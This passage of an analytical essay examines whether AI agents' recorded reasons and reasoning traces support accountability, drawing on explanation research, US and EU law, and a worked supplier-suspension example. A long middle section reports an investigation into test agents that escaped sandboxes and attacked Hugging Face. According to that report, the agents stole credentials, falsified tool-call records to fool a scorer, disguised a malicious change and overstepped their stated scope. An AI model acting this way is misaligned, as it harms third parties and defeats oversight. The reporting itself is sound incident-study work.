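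The results about the models' actions are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which choice was safe. It describes keeping the secret as the safety goal in the dilemmas, but its examples treat revealing the secret as the safe default. The classification of the rationales doesn't depend on which choice was safe.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a model's rationale may be unfaithful, but argue that it can still serve as evidence. In their view, accountability means judging the explanation an actor gives to a *forum*, a body that can ask questions and pass judgement, rather than the hidden process behind the action.

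This approach is right for rules about which grounds are acceptable. US law on street stops is similar. As Grunwald and Fagan explain, an officer's private motive doesn't affect whether a stop is constitutional, so courts look at the facts that could justify it. But the approach doesn't work for rules about motive, such as a ban on suspending suppliers to meet a spending target.

A single rationale might reflect the model's training, the operator's prompt or both. In the paper's own experiment, the same version of LLaMA gave self-interested or moral reasons depending on its instructions. The paper therefore goes too far when it adds that even a rationale written after the decision reveals the model's normative priorities.

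### When the company has something to hide

The main argument against relying on explanations is that whoever supplies them may benefit from misleading the reader. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones. Their main adversarial example is a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know whether the decision was discriminatory, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can successfully challenge.

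Bordt and colleagues examine software that explains a decision after another program has made it. Some methods estimate how much each fact about an applicant counted, and others find a change, such as a higher income, that would have reversed the decision. The researchers argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so a bank can choose a convenient explanation without saying anything demonstrably false.

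Their experiments show how much choice there is:

- Four explanation methods gave markedly different accounts of the same decision about the same person.
- In a standard set of credit data, each person had more than 100 possible explanations of the form "the decision would have been different if".
- Two models that agreed on 94% of medical predictions could give different explanations even where they made the same prediction.
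- A model trained on random answers produced explanations that were hard to tell apart from those of a model that was 96% accurate.

In their view, an independent examiner would not solve the problem. To check whether an explanation is related to the decision, she must be able to run the system on cases she chooses. But then she can test the system for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. Access to the source code wouldn't help her pick the correct explanation either, because there isn't one. Requiring explanations would therefore probably lead people to believe that a decision was objective or justified when it was not.

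Bordt and colleagues did not study reasons written by language models, but a company has plenty of freedom to shape those too. It could run the agent repeatedly until it gave a harmless reason, or instruct it never to mention spending. Timestamps and copies held outside the company make it harder to swap the reason after a complaint, but they don't prevent the company from shaping it beforehand.

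Testing the system directly works better for many questions. To find out whether an agent treats small suppliers worse than large ones, an examiner should submit matched invoices from both and compare the results. The agent's account of its own fairness would add very little.

The argument is weaker in a dispute over one suspension. The supplier usually can't run the agent, and a test wouldn't show which ground the company relied on at the time. The supplier needs to know that ground to decide whether to produce delivery notes or a price list. Bordt and colleagues themselves say it remains unclear what an examiner can establish just by running a system on test cases.

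They also mention that the people affected could pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Suppliers who did this might discover that one company had suspended some of them for matching invoices but paid others with the same kind of invoices. The company could not prevent this comparison by choosing a plausible reason for each case, though vague reasons would make the comparison harder.

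Bordt and colleagues point out that explanations can build trust only if the recipient can test them and the provider expects to keep dealing with the recipient, and so has something to lose from a false one. A company whose own auditors regularly check its agent's claims comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike a supplier who receives a single unexplained sentence from a customer it will never deal with again.

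### When a false reason is worse than none

The blog post on tianpan.co argues that a wrong but fluent reason is worse in a legal proceeding than no reason at all. Investigators may stop looking if they find a convincing reason on file, whereas they know something is missing if there is none.

*Follow the Norm* gives some support to this worry. Two AI judges rated how explicit and internally consistent the models' answers were, and the versions trained on reversed rules scored highest, though the judges agreed only moderately on this rating. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a clear and consistent justification for a harmful action is harder to contest than a confused one, which at least signals that something is wrong. They did not test whether people find clear and consistent justifications harder to contest.

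Whether false reasons do more harm than good depends on what the company does with files that contain no admission. In the illustrative example, 200 of the 1,000 suspensions had an improper cause. Suppose the company can investigate only 100 suspensions, and an investigation always finds an improper cause if there is one. Without justifications, the company would choose cases at random and expect to find 20 improper causes. If the agent admits 25% of improper causes, the company could investigate all 58 suspensions with admissions and 42 others at random, and expect to find about 57.

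If the company instead treated every file without an admission as cleared, it would find 50 improper suspensions and wrongly clear the other 150. Finding 50 is still better than it would do by investigating at random, though the other 150 suppliers might now find it harder to get a hearing. With the agent that admits only 2% of improper causes, the same policy would find four and wrongly clear 196, so the company would do better to ignore the justifications and investigate at random.

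So the objection holds against a company that uses justifications to close files, but not against one that uses them to choose where to look while still investigating a random sample of the rest. Unfortunately, closing files costs less. As a modest safeguard, the blog post recommends labeling each reason as the model's own account, so that nobody later mistakes it for an established finding.

### Reviewers who take the reason on trust

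A reviewer may believe the justification too easily, as the manager did and as AI analysts have done with agents' own accounts. Reviewers have more time than approvers, but they may not use it to check the justification.

American judges review police stops after the event and can ask for evidence, but according to Grunwald and Fagan, they most often defer to officers' expertise and accept that an area has high crime without further proof. In 2000 the federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski complained that, to his colleagues, "it's a high crime area, because the officers say it's a high crime area".

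The checks on facts, consistency and patterns offer some protection because they depend less on how well the agent writes. One employee could list the factual claims in a justification, and another could compare them with the warehouse records without seeing the original text. Reviewers can also count how often a reason holds up, whether or not they find it convincing. It is unclear how much these checks would help human reviewers in practice.

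Grunwald and Fagan propose that courts demand crime data before accepting an officer's claim about an area. A company could apply the same rule to its agent and refuse to record an invoice as a duplicate until someone has compared the delivery notes.

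## Recorded reasoning in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers examined the agents' actions and raw reasoning traces. The researchers' findings, published in August, are a rare example of what recorded reasoning adds to the review of a serious incident.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents began to get around these controls on 8 July. They turned a service for downloading software into a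 message board and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked the attack to its own agents the next day. After an alert on 27 June, staff had already found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

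### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had the contents of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

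Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI analysts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. An unreleased research model had powered the rest. The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The researchers' first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, was incomplete. When the researchers traced a random sample of messages about the attack back to their authors, most of the authors were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

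For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The researchers could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in this set. They discovered only then that agents had falsified some records of their actions. An auditor who receives only the files a company considers relevant could miss something equally important.

### What the actions established

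The records of actions and messages show the order of events and who took part. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. On 10 July another agent posted working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to disclose files. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, and about 700 eventually took part. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

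The researchers had to reconstruct even the sequence of actions, because the transcripts did not give a time for each one. They estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

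The two published accounts also differ in places. OpenAI says an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The figures may refer to different things.

It is hard to say how much the reasoning added, because the AI analysts read actions and reasoning together when they decided which agents had joined the attack, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis without the reasoning. But some findings could hardly have come from the actions alone.

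### Why agents with the answers kept going

At first, the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. Agents did download private datasets, which fit this explanation.

But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. If their only goal was to get answers, they had no obvious reason to spend days attacking another company.

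The agents' recorded reasoning explains why they turned to Hugging Face. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

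The agents' messages also mentioned the scorer, but in a shorthand that the researchers struggled to understand without the surrounding reasoning. Until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Knowing about this mistaken belief changes what OpenAI should do to prevent a repeat. Removing the impossible tasks might have stopped the agents, but hiding the answers better would not have, because the agents could already generate them.

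To see how common the motive was, the researchers had AI analysts tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
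| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysts classed about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. These motives overlap, because an agent might want to read other attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. The researchers did not have time to check the tags carefully, so the difference between 97 and 89 means little.

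The early explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators were more definite in a press statement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes them as saying that the main reason for the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI still says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

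The tags count what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of what influenced them. Their actions give some independent support for the stated motive. Several agents endangered or ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others, which would make little sense if each wanted only its own answer. Some of these runs might have looked like ordinary crashes in an action log without reasoning.

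Weaker support comes from a leading agent whose stated reason for the attack was that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was supposed to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as that reason would predict. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

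A harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point and adds that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The agents might have misunderstood the rules, for example. Fortune suggested in July that they may not have regarded their work as cheating.

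The reasoning traces make that much less likely. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. They found no agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

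A few agents held back. One decided not to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but did not use it because of the ethical risk, though it went on using stolen credentials. An action log would show only that the machines stayed up, not whether an agent had decided against disrupting them or had nothing to gain from it.

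The traces also help explain why no agent alerted a human. The AI analysts searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found ten candidates. The researchers judged between three and six of them to be genuine. One of these agents decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another considered whether it could notify anyone and concluded that there was no user to tell.

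If OpenAI had known only that nobody raised the alarm, it might have assumed that the agents needed a way to report problems. A reporting channel could have helped the few that looked for one, but the rest apparently never considered reporting, since their recorded reasoning does not mention it. However, they may have considered options that they did not write down.

### False actions beside candid reasoning

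The agents in this incident falsified records of their actions but apparently left their recorded reasoning alone, although reviewers might expect the record of actions to be the more trustworthy of the two. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output did not match what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST".

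All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, so they affected far less than 7% of tool calls. There may have been more, because the automated search missed some cases the researchers knew about from other sources, and a skilful forgery might be undetectable. The researchers consider extensive hidden tampering unlikely because they would have expected to find some moderately sophisticated attempts as well.

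The agents aimed to convince an imagined scorer that they had obtained their flags properly. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A separate search found no agent planning to manipulate its own reasoning to fool the scorer, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. Agents discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning. After one test, an agent wrote there that the false output had appeared as intended, so the investigators knew not to believe the entry beside it.

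Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents ignored their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard the possibility of a scorer reading them. The agents may also have picked this up from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

This candour may not last. If it comes from how OpenAI trains its models, a change in training could end it. GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The search would also have missed any manipulation that an agent kept out of its reasoning.

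A record of actions is safer in a system that the agent cannot reach. Some agents edited logs they had access to, but the investigators' transcripts came from a different source, and the researchers found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in those transcripts. They were less certain about the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to its host system by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. Tampering with the messages seems unlikely, but the researchers could not rule it out.

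### What the agents wrote for other readers

None of this reasoning was written to persuade a person or an automated approver, because the agents did not have to ask either one before they attacked Hugging Face. The incident therefore supports keeping reasoning traces more directly than it supports requiring justifications.

Some agents did write short explanations for outsiders, which come closer to justifications. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated testing of changes to software.) Anyone at Hugging Face who relied on the description would have taken the change for a routine check. The agent could therefore produce a bland and plausible explanation for a harmful action. But it was deceiving a target, not asking its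 operator for permission, so the example doesn't show how often a required justification would be false.

Another agent was more open with the others. It had gained access to someone's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It posted the idea on the message board and asked for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. The second agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the attack on Hugging Face's server.

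This exchange was a real approval decision, and the request described the action well enough for the approver to see what was wrong with it. But a company can learn little from it about how an agent would address a human who might stop the whole project.

### AI analysts that took the agents' side

The malicious proposal also exposed a weakness in the investigation. The AI analyst that summarised it did not clearly say that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The second analyst pointed out that the agent had received approval from the message board and might have believed that the project's owner approved too.

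Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The models that Dai and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Reasoning traces may make the problem worse for AI analysts, including those the table of motives depends on, because the traces give them more of the agent's framing to absorb.

The analysts also made plain mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. They wrote well over a thousand pages, far too many for three people to check. The researchers believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the same material in the time available.

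Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the researchers also had to consider whether it might deliberately mislead them. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A company that needs AI to read its logs could reduce this risk by also using an unrelated model and having people read a random sample of transcripts before they see the AI's summaries.

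Missing text was a smaller problem. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. The researchers estimate that they had just over 90% of the agents' message board activity from the main week. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, and the researchers agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The message boards that agents had used in training since May were out of scope, as was the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

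OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim. The rest are paraphrased, and in some paraphrases the researchers mark passages whose meaning they were unsure of. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say that the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

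The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

Critics objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation controls its scope, its text and the investigators' future access. Some want the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access and editorial freedom that air crash investigators have. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the researchers back twice, gave them data that substantially changed their findings, and did not prevent them from publishing findings that reflected badly on it, including the falsified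 records. The criticism seems strongest for what the report could not cover.

METR had asked for much more before this investigation began. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These investigations would look for root causes, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

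| Access METR wants for investigators | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
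| Searches of the training data | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the deepest investigations | None |

Access to the research model would have been especially useful for testing the agents' stated reasons. The investigators could have put the model back in a simulated version of the test, told half the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, and compared how many in each group tried to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers cannot use it either.

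## Challenging a decision with the recorded reason

The suspended supplier is contesting the decision rather than reviewing it, because it wants its invoices paid and is not trying to improve the company's controls. It also has much less evidence than a reviewer, who can open the log, the agent's instructions and the warehouse records. The supplier has only its own files and whatever the company chooses to send.

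An unclear record also harms the supplier more than the auditor. An auditor who can't establish whether the invoices were duplicates can write "undecidable" in the report. If the company gives the supplier the same answer and leaves the suspension in place, the supplier has lost. A complaints procedure therefore has to specify in advance who wins when the evidence is unclear.

### What the supplier can do with each record

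Suppose the company is willing to share some of what it has. The supplier's position depends heavily on which part it gets.

| What the supplier receives | What it can argue | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The action log | The agent never opened the delivery notes, or nobody approved the suspension | Tell which accusation it has to answer |
| The justification | The invoices were for repeat orders | Tell which invoices the agent meant |
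| The justification and the documents it cites | Each invoice has its own delivery note, which the agent did not check | Rule out that something else led to the suspension |
| A new decision on corrected facts | The company has no ground to keep the suspension | Learn why the agent first proposed it |

From the log alone, the supplier could not tell whether it was accused of double billing, overcharging or missing purchase orders, so to be safe it would have to defend itself against all three.

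Even the five-word justification narrows this to one accusation, so the supplier can send delivery notes for its recent repeat orders without knowing which three invoices the agent meant. If the supplier also has the invoice numbers and the earlier invoices, it can send the right notes and point out that matching amounts are normal for a standing order.

The most direct remedy is a new decision based on corrected facts. Unlike a test of what caused the first proposal, it doesn't require the original model and inputs. The supplier only needs a person or a different model to decide again using the delivery notes. If the company uses the same agent again, it should first remove the spending target. Otherwise the agent may accept the notes but find another reason to withhold payment.

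### Something to aim at

A stated reason gives the challenger several ways to attack a decision. The supplier could show that the agent got a fact wrong, because the goods arrived twice. It could argue that the company applied the wrong rule, if the contract allows suspension only after a written warning. Or it could accept the facts and the rule but object that the agent ignored something relevant, such as the two firms' history of identical monthly orders.

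None of these arguments requires the supplier to understand how a language model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make a similar point about automated decisions in general in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They propose giving people *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. For instance, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she now knows what to correct. Wachter and her colleagues argue that learning why the system treats income as relevant may be worthwhile in itself, but the applicant doesn't need to know this to contest the decision.

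A counterfactual is a claim about how the system behaves, which the lender can confirm by running the system again with a different income. An agent's justification is only text the agent wrote, so there is no guarantee that it accurately describes the agent's behavior.

But a true counterfactual can still be selective, as Bordt and colleagues warned. Suppose the accounts agent would not have proposed the suspension if either the matching invoices or the spending target had been absent. The company could truthfully tell the supplier either that different invoices would have led to payment or that lower spending that month would have, but it has a strong incentive to give the first explanation.

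### Refuting the wrong reason

An unfaithful justification may lead someone to contest the wrong reason. Suppose a supplier is accused of billing twice, spends a week collecting delivery notes and proves that it did not. The company replies that the prices were too high anyway. The supplier has used up its time, shown the company its evidence and still not been paid. If the deadline for complaints has passed, it may be unable to answer the new accusation. If it had been given no reason, it might have asked broader questions from the start.

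A simple model shows what makes a reason worth attacking. Let *V* be the amount at stake, *C* the cost of a challenge, *p* the chance that the supplier can refute the stated reason, and *q* the chance that the suspension then falls. A challenge is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

If €6,000 is at stake, a challenge costs €1,000 and the supplier has an 80% chance of refuting the recorded reason, the challenge is worth its cost on average only if *q*, the chance that refuting the reason gets the supplier paid, is above about 21%. If the recorded reason is a decoy, *q* is small, because the company still wants to withhold the money and will look for another way to do it.

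*q* depends on more than faithfulness. A company whose agent made an honest mistake may also look for a second ground, to avoid admitting the error. If the company has committed to lifting the suspension whenever its stated reason fails, *q* is 100% even if the spending target was the real cause. A challenger may therefore gain more from such a commitment than from an agent that reports its reasons faithfully.

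### Holding a decision-maker to the record

US courts have applied a rule of this kind to government agencies since the Supreme Court decided *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud but refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said that it was applying principles the courts had already established.

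The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then argued that its order was justified anyway, because managers have so much influence over a reorganisation. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, since the Commission had not relied on it at the time.

Appeal courts, by contrast, uphold a lower court's correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The Court treated agencies differently because Congress had given certain policy choices to the Commission alone. A court that supplied a better reason would be making the Commission's choice for it. Similarly, in the supplier case, if only a manager may authorise a suspension, a company lawyer who thinks of a new ground after the complaint is defending a decision that the manager never made.

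After the utility's managers won, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time based on the statute and its own experience of reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule had forced the Commission to decide again on grounds it could defend, but the managers ended up no better off.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019) is closer to the decoy problem. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting.

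More than 12,000 pages of internal documents suggested otherwise. Ross had started work on the citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office. When the Justice Department's civil rights staff later agreed to request the question, Commerce officials helped write the request.

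The challengers won without refuting the stated reason. The Court accepted that the decision was reasonable on its face, but sent it back because the sole reason given "seems to have been contrived". It did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful, so the government could have tried again with a better explanation. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* recounts that President Trump at first promised to try again, then gave up. The challengers therefore got the outcome they wanted, perhaps partly because the approaching census left little time for another attempt.

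The ruling would help the supplier only if the matching invoices were a pretext for the suspension. The Court said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because an agency also had unstated reasons, so the stated reason would pass this test if the invoices and the spending target both contributed to the suspension.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the ruling was the first in which the Court overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily allege pretext, and that courts could be drawn into endless disputes over internal documents. Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that the ruling was wrong and that the statute governing US agencies does not forbid pretextual explanations.

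The challengers could not expose the pretext from the stated reason alone. They needed internal documents, and they got most of them only after the government's first file turned out to be incomplete. Similarly, a supplier that sees the agent's justification but not its instructions would have no way to discover the spending target. If a company wants its suppliers to be able to challenge a pretext, it has to let them, or an arbitrator who acts for both sides, see the instructions too.

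### A similar rule for a company's agent

Neither ruling applies to a private company's dealings with its suppliers, but a company could put a similar rule in its contracts. If the recorded reason for a suspension proved false, the company would have to lift the suspension and pay the supplier. To suspend the supplier again for another reason, it would need a new request, justification and approval.

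This would sometimes protect a supplier that deserved to be suspended. For example, the supplier might have overcharged, but the agent cited only duplicate invoices. The company would then have to pay and recover the money later, or quickly submit a new request. That is a real drawback, but it gives the company a reason to make its agent check the grounds for suspension properly the first time.

An agent could also undermine the rule by listing every possible ground, such as duplicate invoices, high prices and late delivery, so that at least one holds up when challenged. The company could reject any ground for which the agent cites no document. It could also count how often each ground fails after a complaint, which would reveal an agent that routinely adds weak ones.

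The rule can't stop a company from finding a new ground each time, as the Commission did, but each attempt would leave a record. A supplier that has refuted two grounds in a month can show both to an arbitrator, which is much better evidence of a pretext than a single mistaken suspension.

### What the law requires

Current law imposes some duties to log and some duties to explain, and only a few of them require the real reason.

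The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which are meant to help companies and authorities identify risks and monitor how a system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't mention reasons. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that companies have to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and their own assessment of its risks.

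*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. On that view, a log should show what the manager was asked to decide as well as what the agent did.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone who complains in the seventh month may find the evidence gone. The article also requires these organisations to tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Without this notice, many people would not know there was anything to contest.

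Only Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article contains no test of accuracy, though a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. It also doesn't give the person a right to have the decision changed.

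In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not include it among the postponed provisions, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only later. The right therefore seems to be in force from August 2026, though people may be unable to use it until December 2027. Even then, systems already on the market will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

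The supplier would probably gain nothing from this, because Annex III does not list checks on business invoices. The annex covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Someone dismissed on an agent's recommendation would have a much stronger claim, because the annex lists decisions to end work-related contracts.

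### A good score and a refused contract

In the EU data protection case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the information she received from the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not match the decision.

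The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not be enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the agency also had to account for the difference between the result of the actual profiling and the result it had given her.

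Giving people a formula would not satisfy the CJEU, because most could not use it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017, when they thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did little to help people challenge automated decisions. The court has since interpreted the regulation more broadly than they expected.

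Because the case concerned a credit score, it is unclear how this would apply to an agent that writes its own justifications. On a natural reading, though, a company that described its agent's invoice check but left out the spending target would not have described the procedure it actually applied. The company also could not meet the duty just by forwarding the agent's justification, since it would have to know whether the justification was accurate.

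The right is also limited in scope. The GDPR protects individuals, so a supplier that is a limited company can't rely on it. The relevant rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company might deny that a decision was solely automated if a manager had clicked "approve". That click may not deserve much weight if the manager read five words and checked nothing.

### The actual reasons for refusing credit

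US law on consumer credit is the most explicit about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The regulation's official commentary requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons, without omitting a principal one, even if the applicant would not understand why a factor matters.

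The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. The applicant can then check whether the lender has the right dates, but may not learn what would have changed the result. She could get more detail under the EU ruling, while the US rule is clearer that omitting a factor is a violation.

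A lender that used a language model to write these reasons would have to check them against the factors its credit system had used. This is easier when a scoring formula makes the decision than when the language model also makes it. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It said this in guidance, which it can withdraw far more easily than it can change the regulation.

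| Duty | What someone must keep or provide | Must it reflect the actual reason? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | No reason required | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Those logs, for at least six months | No reason required | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied at most | Not postponed, but depends on rules that are |
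| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Yes | In force |
| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Yes | In force |

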